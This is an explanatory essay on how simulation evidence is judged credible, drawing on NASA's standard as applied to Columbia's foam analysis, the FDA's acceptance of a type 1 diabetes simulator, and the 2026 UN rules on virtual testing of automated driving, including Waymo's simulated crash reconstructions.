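Each factor has levels from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. A team must meet every condition of a level to reach it. For validation, level 1 requires a model whose concept suits the problem. At level 2, some important results must match measurements from a similar system. Level 3 requires measurements from the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires measurements from the real system in its actual environment across its whole range of operation.

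A team can also reach levels 2 to 4 if its model matches a more detailed one that already meets the conditions for that level. The FAA's method for aircraft seats would not allow this.

NASA decides how strictly to apply the standard by considering how bad a wrong decision could be and how much the decision depends on the model. Crater would have fallen into the strictest category because a mistake could kill the crew and managers had little other evidence.

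### Scoring the Crater analysis

The scores below are the author's own illustration and cover only the tile analysis.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, for small debris | 2 | Engineers had compared Crater with tests on real tile material, but not on groups of tiles |
| Fit between proposed and permitted use | 0 | The foam was three times the maximum diameter, and the equation omitted the tile's dense layer |
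| Uncertainty in the results | 1 | The team identified the main unknowns but could not say how wrong Crater might be at this size |

The score of 2 is slightly generous, because it requires counting a consistent overestimate as a good match. It applies only to the small debris for which engineers had developed Crater. A lenient scorer might raise the 0 to 1, arguing that leaving out the dense layer made Crater's prediction more cautious, but could not raise it to 2, because that level allows only moderate differences from earlier uses.

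The team tried several foam sizes and points of impact, which is a start towards level 2 for uncertainty. Level 2 also requires quantifying most sources of uncertainty, and the largest source was probably Crater itself.

The three scores average 1, which hides the 0 for fit and shows why NASA advises against combining factors. Managers who saw that 0 would have known that Crater could not rule out a hole in the wing, though not that there was one. The scoring is easier in hindsight, but the team already knew on 24 January that the foam was far too large for the model.

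### What managers must be told

NASA's standard requires analysts to give decision-makers an estimate of the uncertainty, in numbers or words, or state clearly that they have no estimate. They must also explain how they arrived at any estimate and pass on the required warning if the model was used outside its validated range. For Crater, analysts could have warned that the foam's volume was about 640 times the largest tested and that the effect on the predicted depth was unknown.

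The report must include the scores, any shortfall from the project's target levels, and the qualifications of the people who did the work. In Columbia's case, managers would have learned that the analyst had used Crater only twice before. The standard only recommends including dissenting technical opinions, which seems too weak given how many engineers still wanted pictures.

These duties apply to a project only if its own directives cite the standard, although NASA highly recommends using the standard for critical decisions. Projects can also adapt the requirements with approval. Even a complete report does little good if a manager passes on only its conclusion, as McCormack largely did.

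### What revision B changed

Earlier editions rated a model's development and its use in a single assessment. Revision B separates them, so a team that builds a model for others can rate it before anyone uses it. Whoever uses it later must still check whether it suits the new problem. This separation would have been useful for Crater, whose developers had not designed it for large foam.

The revision also turned several recommendations into requirements, such as keeping the data used to develop a model and providing instructions for using it. Engineers must now track a model's known defects and assess the risks of relying on its results.

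The accompanying handbook, which NASA approved in February 2026, extends the approach to AI models that predict how a real system will behave. It calls for evidence about the training data and for tests on separate data. According to the handbook, this may be difficult or impossible when the developer keeps the training data secret.

### Whether scoring becomes paperwork

A team under pressure could fill in all 11 scores without thinking harder about the model. Something similar had already happened in the shuttle programme. After a large piece of foam came off the tank in 1983, NASA opened a formal anomaly and closed it once workers had repaired the shuttle's tiles, but the closing documents did not mention correcting the cause. By 2002, managers were debating whether to label foam loss an "accepted risk" or "not a safety-of-flight issue", and the shuttles kept flying under either label.

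Many of the requirements in NASA's simulation standard are to keep a record, so a team can comply by recording that it did not do something, such as a sensitivity analysis. The record is still useful if a manager reads it and asks why the work was not done.

NASA replies in its handbook that the standard seems complex mainly because modelling is complex. Teams can point to evidence they already have instead of writing new documents. They can also drop requirements that don't fit their model, if they justify doing so. NASA defends the handbook's worksheet by citing research in which surgical checklists were associated with fewer deaths and complications.

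The first three replies answer the complaint about workload fairly well. The comparison with surgery is less convincing, because a surgical team can confirm most items on a checklist immediately, while deciding whether a model suits a new problem takes judgement. A better safeguard is the highest level of technical review, where independent reviewers must reproduce the findings. But that takes time, and the Columbia team had only a week before its briefing.

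## The diabetes simulator that replaced animal trials

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials of automated insulin delivery. Three months later the agency let researchers try a dosing algorithm on people after testing it only on virtual patients. The simulator's developers, at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova, could keep comparing it with real patients, unlike the engineers who ran Crater during Columbia's flight, who could not check their model against the actual damage. They eventually found that the 2008 version produced about half as many episodes of low glucose as real patients had.

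### A balance of glucose

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump that delivers it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and heart over years. Too much can push glucose below 70 mg/dl, which is dangerous within minutes or hours because the brain runs mainly on glucose and can store very little. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing with a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and an algorithm that sets the dose from the sensor's readings.

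The UVA/Padova simulator calculates how a patient's glucose responds to food and insulin. Its central equation is a balance:

change in blood glucose = glucose from the meal + glucose from the liver − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss through the kidneys − net flow into other tissues

Food passes through a simulated stomach and gut before its glucose reaches the blood. The liver releases less glucose when insulin or blood glucose is high. The brain and red blood cells use a constant amount, while muscle and fat take up more as insulin rises. The kidneys remove glucose only when blood glucose is above a threshold. Insulin from the pump takes time to get from the skin into the blood, and more time to act.

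Suppose that after a meal the gut supplies 5 mg of glucose per kilogram of body weight each minute and the liver supplies 1 mg. The brain and red blood cells use 1 mg, the kidneys remove none, and 2 mg flows into other tissues, so the blood gains 3 mg per kilogram each minute. If that glucose spreads through 2 decilitres of fluid per kilogram, its concentration rises by 1.5 mg/dl a minute, or 30 mg/dl in 20 minutes if nothing else changes. But the flows change constantly, so the simulator recalculates them in small time steps.

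The 2008 model has 26 adjustable values. The most important describe how strongly insulin reduces the liver's release of glucose and how strongly it moves glucose into tissue. Each virtual patient is one set of all 26 values.

### Where the virtual patients came from

Many combinations of flows can produce the same glucose curve, so the developers needed measurements of each flow. At the time they had these only for people without diabetes. *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) describes the experiment, in which researchers gave 204 people a meal containing a glucose tracer and infused two more tracers into their blood. This let the researchers estimate how much glucose came from the meal, how much came from the liver and how much the body used.

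The developers fitted the model to each of the 204 people. They used the fits to calculate each parameter's average and how the parameters varied together, so that a random draw would be less likely to combine values that don't occur in the same person.

The developers then turned simulated people without diabetes into patients with it. They replaced the pancreas's own insulin with insulin from a pump and changed some of the average values. According to *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014), they assumed that the liver releases more glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, and that insulin works better in children and less well in adolescents than in adults. They kept the spread of values found in adults without diabetes. Finally, they drew 100 simulated adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children at random.

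Deriving the virtual children from the people in the tracer study therefore required two assumptions, but the developers did check the result against patients. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports that the simulator reproduced how widely patients differ in their response to a unit of insulin. It also reproduced glucose recordings from children in a clinical trial and from adults in whom researchers had induced moderately low glucose.

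### How an algorithm meets its patients

A tester chooses the patients, a sensor, a pump and a schedule of meals. The simulated sensor sends the algorithm a reading, the algorithm sets a dose, the simulated pump delivers it, and the model calculates what happens to the patient's glucose before the next reading. Afterwards the software reports how much time each patient spent within, above and below the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dl. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, reports that simulating a day for one patient takes under two seconds, so simulating a day for all 300 patients, one after another, would take about ten minutes.

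The sensor model matters as much as the patient model, since an algorithm that works with perfect readings may overdose a patient when the readings are wrong. Real sensors lag behind blood glucose, and their errors tend to persist from one reading to the next. Kovatchev and colleagues compared simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. About 69% of the real readings and 67% of the simulated ones were within 10 mg/dl of the true value.

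In one demonstration, an algorithm that only reacted to sensor readings gave a virtual patient too much insulin after meals, and glucose fell too low a few hours later. Researchers had already seen this problem in people using a similar algorithm. A second algorithm, which predicted glucose and received meal information in advance, generally avoided it. Kovatchev and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have fixed the problem in the reactive algorithm.

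The simulator can also run tests that would be unethical on people. In one, a faulty pump empties its 300-unit insulin reservoir at top speed. Blood glucose falls from 110 to 70 mg/dl in 37.5 minutes in a very insulin-sensitive virtual patient, and in over two hours in an insensitive one. These times could help an engineer decide how quickly an alarm must sound. But they are extrapolations, like a simulated deep stall, because nobody has measured a patient during such an overdose.

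### What acceptance allowed

The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing insulin-dosing algorithms before human trials. The developers filed a description of it with the agency and expected other researchers to use simulations to support their own applications. In April 2008 the FDA granted an investigational device exemption, which permits a trial of an unapproved device on people. Kovatchev and colleagues write that the evidence for the algorithm's safety and effectiveness came entirely from simulation.

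The agency accepted the simulator only for limited purposes, and it did not approve an artificial pancreas. Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation "a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". Good results on virtual patients could get an algorithm into a supervised trial, but only human trials could show whether it worked in people. Dalla Man and colleagues add that the FDA accepted both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor only for single-meal scenarios. The software could simulate three meals a day for a month, but the results would have been unrealistic because a virtual patient's response to insulin never changed.

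Within these limits the decision was sensible. The simulator only had to be a better screen than the animal trials it replaced, and a small group of animals can't represent the differences between a child who is very sensitive to insulin and an adult who isn't. It probably was a better screen, though its developers argued this instead of measuring it.

The first multinational trial followed in 2008 and 2009. Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues designed its algorithm entirely on the 300 virtual patients and reported the results in *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (2010). Compared with conventional pump treatment, the algorithm cut episodes of low glucose at night from 23 to 5 and raised the time patients spent in the overnight target range from 64% to 78%. The simulator was evidently useful for designing an algorithm, but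 testing the accuracy of its predictions requires giving real and virtual patients the same food and insulin.

### The missing episodes of low glucose

Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that later trials of automated insulin delivery produced much more low glucose than the simulator did. The original checks had not exposed this. The simulator could reproduce an episode that researchers had induced, but that is little evidence that it can predict how often episodes happen by themselves. Analysts who provoke operator errors in a control-room simulator likewise have difficulty estimating how often those errors happen unprovoked.

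Visentin reports that the developers then compared both versions with 96 recordings from 24 adult patients, who had each eaten two dinners and two breakfasts in hospital. For each recording, they gave all 100 virtual adults the same meal and insulin as the real patient, and kept the virtual adult whose glucose curve best fitted the patient's.

| Measure | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
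|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dl) | 157 | 156 | 157 |
| Episodes above 180 mg/dl | 72 | 61 | 67 |
| Episodes below 70 mg/dl | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Time below 70 mg/dl | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Agreement in the low range | – | 40.7% | 86.4% |

The last row gives the share of low-range comparisons in which the simulated glucose was accurate or the error was clinically harmless. In the normal and high ranges, both versions scored above 99%.

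The 2008 version matched average glucose almost exactly but missed nearly half of the episodes most likely to kill a patient, so an algorithm would look safer in the simulator than it was. The 2013 version came much closer to the correct number of episodes but overstated the time patients spent in them. Overstating the danger is a better error for a screening tool, although it could lead a developer to reject a good algorithm.

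The comparison favored the simulator because it matched each real patient with the best of 100 virtual adults. Even so, the 2008 version missed almost half the episodes. A good match shows only that someone in the virtual population behaves like the patient after one meal, not that the simulator could have predicted the patient's glucose or that the virtual population contains the right mix of people. On average, the chosen virtual adult differed from the patient by 18% in body weight and by 67% in the amount of carbohydrate that a unit of insulin covers. No single virtual adult could match the same person after both dinner and breakfast.

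### What the new versions corrected

The 2013 version changed how the simulator models falling glucose. Experiments had shown that insulin drives glucose into tissue more effectively once glucose drops below a certain level, which can speed up the fall. The new version added this effect, along with glucagon, a hormone that helps end the fall by making the liver release glucose.

The developers also lowered the virtual patients' average resting glucose from 140 to 120 mg/dl, in line with recent trials. This probably accounts for some of the additional low-glucose episodes, since the patients start closer to the threshold for low glucose. They now reject virtual patients whose values are too unusual, because random draws can produce biologically implausible people.

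*The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that replaced the fixed response to insulin with insulin sensitivity that varies through the day. This version also reproduces the rise in glucose that many patients have at night. The daily patterns came from a tracer study of only 20 patients. On average, insulin worked less well at breakfast than later in the day, but patients varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Visentin sorted the patients into seven patterns and gave each virtual patient one of them. This extended the simulator's validated range from one meal to one day, but a patient may use a device for years.

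### From a question to a credibility goal

The FDA accepted the simulator before the agency had a general method for deciding how much evidence a medical model needs. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published such a method in its V&V 40 standard. The FDA recognises the standard and used it as the basis for its 2023 guidance on models in device submissions. Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, counted nine steps in the draft guidance, but the core of the method is a short chain of reasoning.

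A company starts with the question of interest, which is the decision to be made. It then states the context of use, including what other evidence will help answer the question. Next it rates model influence, which is how much the answer depends on the model compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong answer could do. Together these ratings determine the model risk, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision and someone gets hurt.

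Before testing, the company sets credibility goals in proportion to the model risk. V&V 40 breaks credibility down into factors such as software quality, the number of test samples, how closely the simulated and test results match, and how relevant the tests are to the context of use. For test samples, a low goal might be a single specimen, while a high goal might be enough specimens to support a statistical conclusion.

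V&V 40, like NASA's standard, does not specify a required accuracy, while the FAA's circular on aircraft seats gives default tolerances. Seat tests have the same few outputs every time, but medical models simulate things as different as heart valves and glucose, so one percentage would make little sense. The drawback is that a company and a reviewer can disagree about whether a risk is medium or high, and V&V 40 provides no way to resolve the disagreement.

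### One simulator, two roles

The following table applies the method to the simulator in its role since 2008 and in a hypothetical role as the only evidence for approving a device. The ratings are illustrative.

| Step | Screen before a human trial | Only evidence for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Is the algorithm safe enough to try on a few supervised adults? | Is it safe and effective for everyone who will use it at home? |
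| Context of use | Replaces animal trials | Replaces animal and human trials |
| Model influence | High | High |
| Decision consequence | Medium | High |
| Model risk | Medium | High |
| Credibility goal | Finds algorithms that often cause low glucose | Predicts how often low glucose occurs in each group of users, within a tolerance set in advance |

The model has high influence in the first role, because the human trial can't inform the decision to start it, and in April 2008 the FDA had only simulations of how the algorithm would perform. The risk is lower in this role because the consequences of an error are less severe. In a trial, staff can measure a patient's blood glucose every half hour, take over the pump and give glucose, while a patient at home may be asleep and unable to respond.

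Suppose the FDA required patients to spend no more than 3% of their time below 70 mg/dl, and a company tested a treatment on the 2008 simulator. If the results matched the hospital comparison, simulated patients would spend 2.5% of their time below 70 mg/dl and the treatment would pass, but real patients would spend 4.0%. Doctors would discover this in a supervised trial with a few dozen people. If the simulation were the only evidence, the company would sell the treatment before anyone discovered the error. Simulating more patients would make the 2.5% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4.0%.

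The second role therefore needs more validation, and of a different kind. The hospital comparison covered 24 adults for a few hours after a meal. Approval for home use would require comparisons in adolescents and children, over weeks or months, including days when people exercise, fall ill or forget to enter a meal in the device. As of 2016 the simulator did not model exercise. The strongest test would be to publish predictions for a new human trial before it started, then check whether the results fell within the agreed tolerance.

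A human trial with 100 patients will probably miss a pump fault that happens once in 10,000 years of use, and nobody would deliberately cause one in a patient, so simulation may still be the main evidence about such a fault even at approval. In that case it would be wiser to limit the harm, for instance with a pump that physically can't empty its reservoir quickly, than to rely on the exact figure of 37.5 minutes.

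### AI models in drug decisions

The 2023 guidance applies to the glucose model but not to a program trained only on patient records. For drugs, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a similar method for AI models. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes it as a seven-step process for judging a model's output in a specific context of use, based on model risk.

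One example in the draft involves a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for a day after taking it. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model's influence is high because its output alone determines who leaves, and the consequence is high because a participant wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction away from medical care. If a doctor also assessed each participant independently, the influence would be lower.

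The document was still a draft in February 2026, according to Davies's *The FDA* (2026). The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed the January 2025 version in mid-2026, and the agency appears not to have issued a final one. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes as points for companies to consider.

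### How far virtual trials had got by late 2026

On 21 September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations for drugs and biological products, and recognises computer models as an acceptable method. Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA Made Simulation Admissible. The Hard Part Is Whose Simulation Counts* (2026) points out that the rule leaves the standard of evidence unchanged and doesn't cover devices. The rule allows for drugs in general roughly what the FDA allowed for one kind of device in 2008, when it let the diabetes simulator replace animal trials but not human ones.

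Simulation has replaced some human studies too. Certara (2026), which sells simulation software, announced in March that the FDA had accepted its model's predictions in place of at least ten clinical pharmacology studies of asciminib, a leukaemia drug. Such studies measure how the body absorbs and eliminates a drug and how other medicines affect this. The model used measurements of asciminib in patients and healthy volunteers to predict results for doses and drug combinations that nobody had tested. Its influence was high, but only over narrow questions close to existing data. Ordinary clinical trials were still used to test whether the drug controls leukaemia.

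AI models have less official standing. Absentia Labs (2026) announced in July that the FDA had admitted its AI model of liver damage to a qualification programme. Admission means the agency will consider the evidence, but the model has not yet qualified. As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have approved any new drug or device on virtual trials alone.

Some products combine both kinds of model. Adsilico, a British company that raised £10 million in October 2026, uses generative AI to create synthetic hearts and blood vessels from patients' scans, then simulates the physics of an implant inside each one. Nexithon Technologies notes that the 2023 guidance covers the physics but not the AI that generates the anatomy. The diabetes simulator shows why virtual patients need checking as well as equations. Its developers had to correct the equations for falling glucose, but they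 also had to change the virtual patients' resting glucose and discard those who could not exist.

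## Automated driving and the 2026 UN rules on virtual testing

An automated driving system does all of the driving, though often only on certain roads or in good weather. No single physical test can serve as a baseline for a car that has to cope with children, roadworks, ambulances and low sun, as a crash test does for an aircraft seat. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for these systems. Manufacturers may use simulation as part of their evidence if they can show that it is credible, and assessors largely use their own judgement to decide whether they have.

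### Why road miles run out

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a test fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. If the true rate is p deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). That chance falls to about 5% when pn reaches 3. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, its rate is therefore below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

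Kalra and Paddock used a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. For 3/n to equal that rate, n has to be 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about twelve and a half years.

That assumes no deaths. After one death, the upper bound is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, and the same fleet must drive 435 million miles, which takes nearly 20 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, rather than just no worse, would take about 11 billion miles and 500 years.

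Large robotaxi fleets can now cover some of these distances, but only after they are allowed onto public roads. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) adds that a software change can require new evidence, and that road testing exposes other people to the failures the developer is looking for.

### What simulated miles leave out

A computer cluster can simulate 10 billion miles without endangering anyone. To see what those miles are worth, split the real rate of fatal failures into two parts:

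total rate = rate in situations the simulator represents + rate in all other situations

If the simulated traffic has a realistic mix of situations, n simulated miles without a failure put an upper bound of 3/n on the first part. The developer can learn about the second part only from the real world. The table is for a developer that has also driven 10 million real miles without a death, and it gives rates in deaths per 100 million miles.

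| Simulated miles | Upper bound, represented situations | Upper bound, all other situations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3 | 30 |
| 1 billion | 0.3 | 30 |
| 10 billion | 0.03 | 30 |

Running a hundred times as much simulation shrinks the first bound a hundredfold but leaves the second at 30, about 27 times the human rate. The 10 million road miles had already put the total below 30, so on these figures alone the simulation hasn't lowered the bound on the total. The simulation is useful only if the developer has some other reason to think the second part is small.

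One such reason might come from estimating how often cars will meet new kinds of situation. A statistical rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates this rate by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total amount of observation. If 20 kinds of situation appear exactly once in 10 million miles of driving, cars will meet a new kind about twice per million miles, or 200 times per 100 million. To keep deaths in such situations below one per 100 million miles, fewer than 1 in 200 of them can end in a death. A developer could argue that a car meets this limit, for instance because it slows down whenever it can't reliably identify what is around it. But that argument depends on the car's design and on physical tests, and the count depends on what the developer regards as a new kind of situation.

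A situation also belongs in the second part if the simulator includes it but gets it wrong, for example by simulating rain and lorries but not the spray from the lorries' wheels. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the difference between a simulated test and its real counterpart the reality gap. They say that simulated conditions that are too benign create false confidence, because failures that would happen on the road never appear. They add that errors in the simulator can also cause false alarms, and engineers then waste time fixing failures that don't happen in reality.

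### From the EU rule to Regulation 185

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) was an early binding rule on simulated evidence. It covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, and automated parking in set facilities. One of its stated aims is to give authorities criteria for assessing results from "virtual toolchains". Such a toolchain consists of the linked models, data and software that produce a simulated test, covering the road, traffic, sensors, brakes, tyres and the driving software itself. The European Union has since amended the regulation to add separate requirements for automated parking.

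*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where countries negotiate vehicle rules, covers less automated systems. These steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible and keeps watching the road. The regulation has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains, but also requires an audit, physical tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after sale. A driver may still catch a fault that the simulation missed, while a fully automated car may have nobody in a position to do so.

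Work on worldwide rules for automated driving began in 2019. By July 2024, negotiators were considering UNECE's *ADS* (2024), a draft that turned the forum's earlier guidelines on virtual testing into regulatory provisions. The negotiations produced two texts with a shared technical basis, because the world's vehicle regulators belong to two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, which the EU, Japan and South Korea apply, an authority approves a vehicle type before sale and other members recognise the approval. The 1998 treaty includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the 1998 treaty's technical regulations as non-binding templates that each country can choose whether to adopt.

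| Rule | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in listed uses | In force since September 2022 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance with a responsible driver | In force since 22 September 2024 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems, 1958 treaty | Adopted by the forum; due to enter into force at the end of January 2027 |
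| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving systems, 1998 treaty | Established on 24 June 2026 |

The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation will take effect when that period ends unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the framework would enter into force sooner, in roughly a month.

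The global regulation has no comparable date. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), twelve parties voted for it, including the United States, China and the EU, and three countries abstained. Members are now expected to start their own rulemaking. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that a country that decides not to incorporate the text must notify the forum and give its reasons. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. China has told the forum that it is preparing a more detailed national regulation.

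### What a manufacturer must show about its toolchain

The new UN texts require manufacturers' virtual tools to meet credibility criteria. According to UNECE's summary, an amendment submitted in June requires manufacturers to document the scope of each toolchain and identify its limitations. Annex III of the EU regulation sets out the steps of a credibility assessment, and the annex to Regulation 171 follows the same outline.

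The manufacturer first states the toolchain's purpose and limits. A toolchain might cover emergency braking on dry city streets at up to 60 km/h but not model snow or cyclists riding against traffic. The manufacturer must also consider how much the safety decision depends on each tool and how much harm an error could do, which is similar to model risk in medical devices.

It then has to account for its data. If engineers adjusted the tyre model to fit braking tests on one type of asphalt, the records must show which tests they used, how good the measurements were and whether they cover the intended use. An assessor should be able to trace any simulated result back to the settings that produced it. The EU regulation also covers the experience of the people who build and run the toolchain, which was a weakness in the Columbia foam analysis.

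The manufacturer next verifies the toolchain and analyses which inputs affect the results most. It then validates the toolchain against physical tests. It chooses what to compare, such as the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian, or the time to collision, which is the distance between them divided by their closing speed. It also sets and justifies the threshold for an acceptable match. The validation must cover the separate models and how they work together.

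An invented example shows why the second of these matters. A car is travelling at 54 km/h when a pedestrian comes into view 26 metres ahead. The manufacturer has set a 10% tolerance for each quantity.

| Quantity | Track test | Simulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 0.70 s | 0.65 s | −7% |
| Deceleration | 7.0 m/s² | 7.3 m/s² | +4% |
| Stopping distance | 26.6 m | 25.2 m | −5% |
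| Outcome | Hits the pedestrian at about 10 km/h | Stops 0.8 m short | Opposite |

The simulation is within tolerance on every measure but still gives the wrong result for whether the car hits the pedestrian. If the pedestrian had come into view at 40 metres, the real and simulated cars would both have stopped easily, and the same errors would not have mattered. A sensible manufacturer would therefore run most of its track tests near the point where the car only just succeeds.

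The statement of uncertainty should reveal such a case. It has to cover both what the engineers don't know about the real car and any randomness in the simulation. If they put the uncertainty in stopping distance at 10%, or 2.5 metres, a predicted gap of 0.8 metres is too small to support a pass. Dividing the margin by the uncertainty, as in the European helicopter guidelines, gives about 0.3, far below 1.

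Finally, the manufacturer must record what changed in each version of the toolchain, review new versions before using them, and keep the version that produced the approval evidence so that a disputed test can be repeated two years later. Because a toolchain may change every few weeks, the validation tests need to be quick and easy enough to rerun.

### Who checks, and how

Under the EU regulation, national approval authorities assess the evidence, either themselves or through technical services, which are test organisations they appoint. Regulation 185 works similarly. The global regulation uses the more neutral term "assessor" because some countries have no approval authority for vehicles. In the United States, for example, manufacturers certify their own compliance, and NHTSA mostly investigates afterwards.

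The assessor reviews the manufacturer's safety management and its safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. The assessor can then run confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal for the accompanying guidance, allows these tests to be virtual if they fall within the toolchain's scope and capability. The tests may take place inside the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, at their boundary, or beyond them.

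A virtual confirmatory test can reveal that a manufacturer left out an awkward scenario or misreported a result, but it can't reveal an error in the toolchain if the assessor uses the same one. For the pedestrian above, the assessor would see the car stop 0.8 metres short, as reported. Only a physical test, or possibly a simulator built by someone else from other data, could expose the error. *ADS* (2026), from the American engineering society SAE, proposed that confirmatory testing should verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's own tests and that assessors could ask for extra scenarios. That seems right, and it would be worth doing at least some of those checks on the track.

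The forum's guidance document is meant to help authorities interpret the rules consistently, without adding obligations. It was unfinished when the rules were adopted. In September 2026 the working party sent a revised draft to the forum's November session for information, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption. Regulation 185 may therefore apply for about two months before its guidance is adopted.

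The rules set few pass marks. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The benchmark for the car is a competent and careful human driver. The EU regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate by the 3/n rule, which would take a hundred cars running day and night 34 years. The regulation applies this death rate to the driving system and gives no equivalent figure for simulator accuracy.

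### Simulated tests repeated on a track

Fremont and colleagues made one of the more direct comparisons of simulated and real tests in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They simulated a car meeting a pedestrian, picked some safe and some unsafe tests, and repeated them with a real car on a Californian test track. On the track, 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe again, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were safe again.

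Over a third of the simulated failures were what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false alarms, and about 7% of the simulated passes gave what they call false confidence. These results are useful for choosing track tests, since a simulated failure was far more likely than a simulated pass to be followed by a failure on the track. They are much weaker as evidence for approval. One wrong pass in 15 would be intolerable if simulation replaced the track. The samples could also be very small, because the percentages are consistent with the track confirming just 5 of 8 simulated failures and 14 of 15 simulated passes. If only 15 passes were checked and one was wrong, the true share of wrong passes could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 30%.

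*Mixed* methods put a real car among simulated traffic, which removes the need to model the car's brakes and tyres. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) compares such a platform with real driving in five situations: following a car, changing lanes, turning left across traffic, roundabouts and junctions without signals. It reports a strong correlation between the two sets of data, but data can correlate strongly despite a constant error. If a simulated car always stopped 1.4 metres too early, its stopping distances would correlate perfectly with the real ones, yet it would avoid hitting the pedestrian in the example. All five situations are also ordinary ones, where real data are easy to collect.

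Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving tests. About three quarters tried to reduce the difference, mostly by making scenes, traffic or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 reported more than one of four types of measure (sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes). A regulator needs to know whether an improvement such as a more realistic camera image changes the verdict of the test, and the reviewers found that even reporting several types of measure doesn't establish this.

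### Waymo's simulated crashes and its road record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, is a rare case where a developer's simulated evidence can be compared with what happened later. In 2021 Scanlon and colleagues, who worked for the company, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, then replaced one of the vehicles in each with a simulated Waymo car.

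| Role of the simulated Waymo car | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle that started the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The other vehicle | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three crashes that didn't change, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Some crashes appear in both rows because the researchers simulated the car in each role. Overall, the car avoided the crash in 84 of 91 simulations, or 92%.

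Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, published the road data in 2025. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%.

The two results agree in direction, and the road data are good evidence that the cars have serious crashes less often than human drivers, but they are a weaker test of the simulator. The 92% is a share of past fatal crashes, while the 85% compares rates of serious crashes of every kind, so the numbers would not have to agree even if the simulator were perfect. The confidence interval is also so wide that a much worse simulator could have passed. A proper test would have needed a prediction of the road result, published before the cars drove those miles.

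The reconstructions were also unlikely to include mistakes that only a machine would make, because they started from crashes that human drivers had had. They could show that a Waymo car doesn't speed or drive drunk, and speeding and drunk driving account for many deaths. But in 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because some had driven into gates, chains and similar barriers that a human driver would normally see. Failures of this kind belong to the second part of the rate in the earlier calculation, and a billion more reruns of human crashes would not have revealed them.

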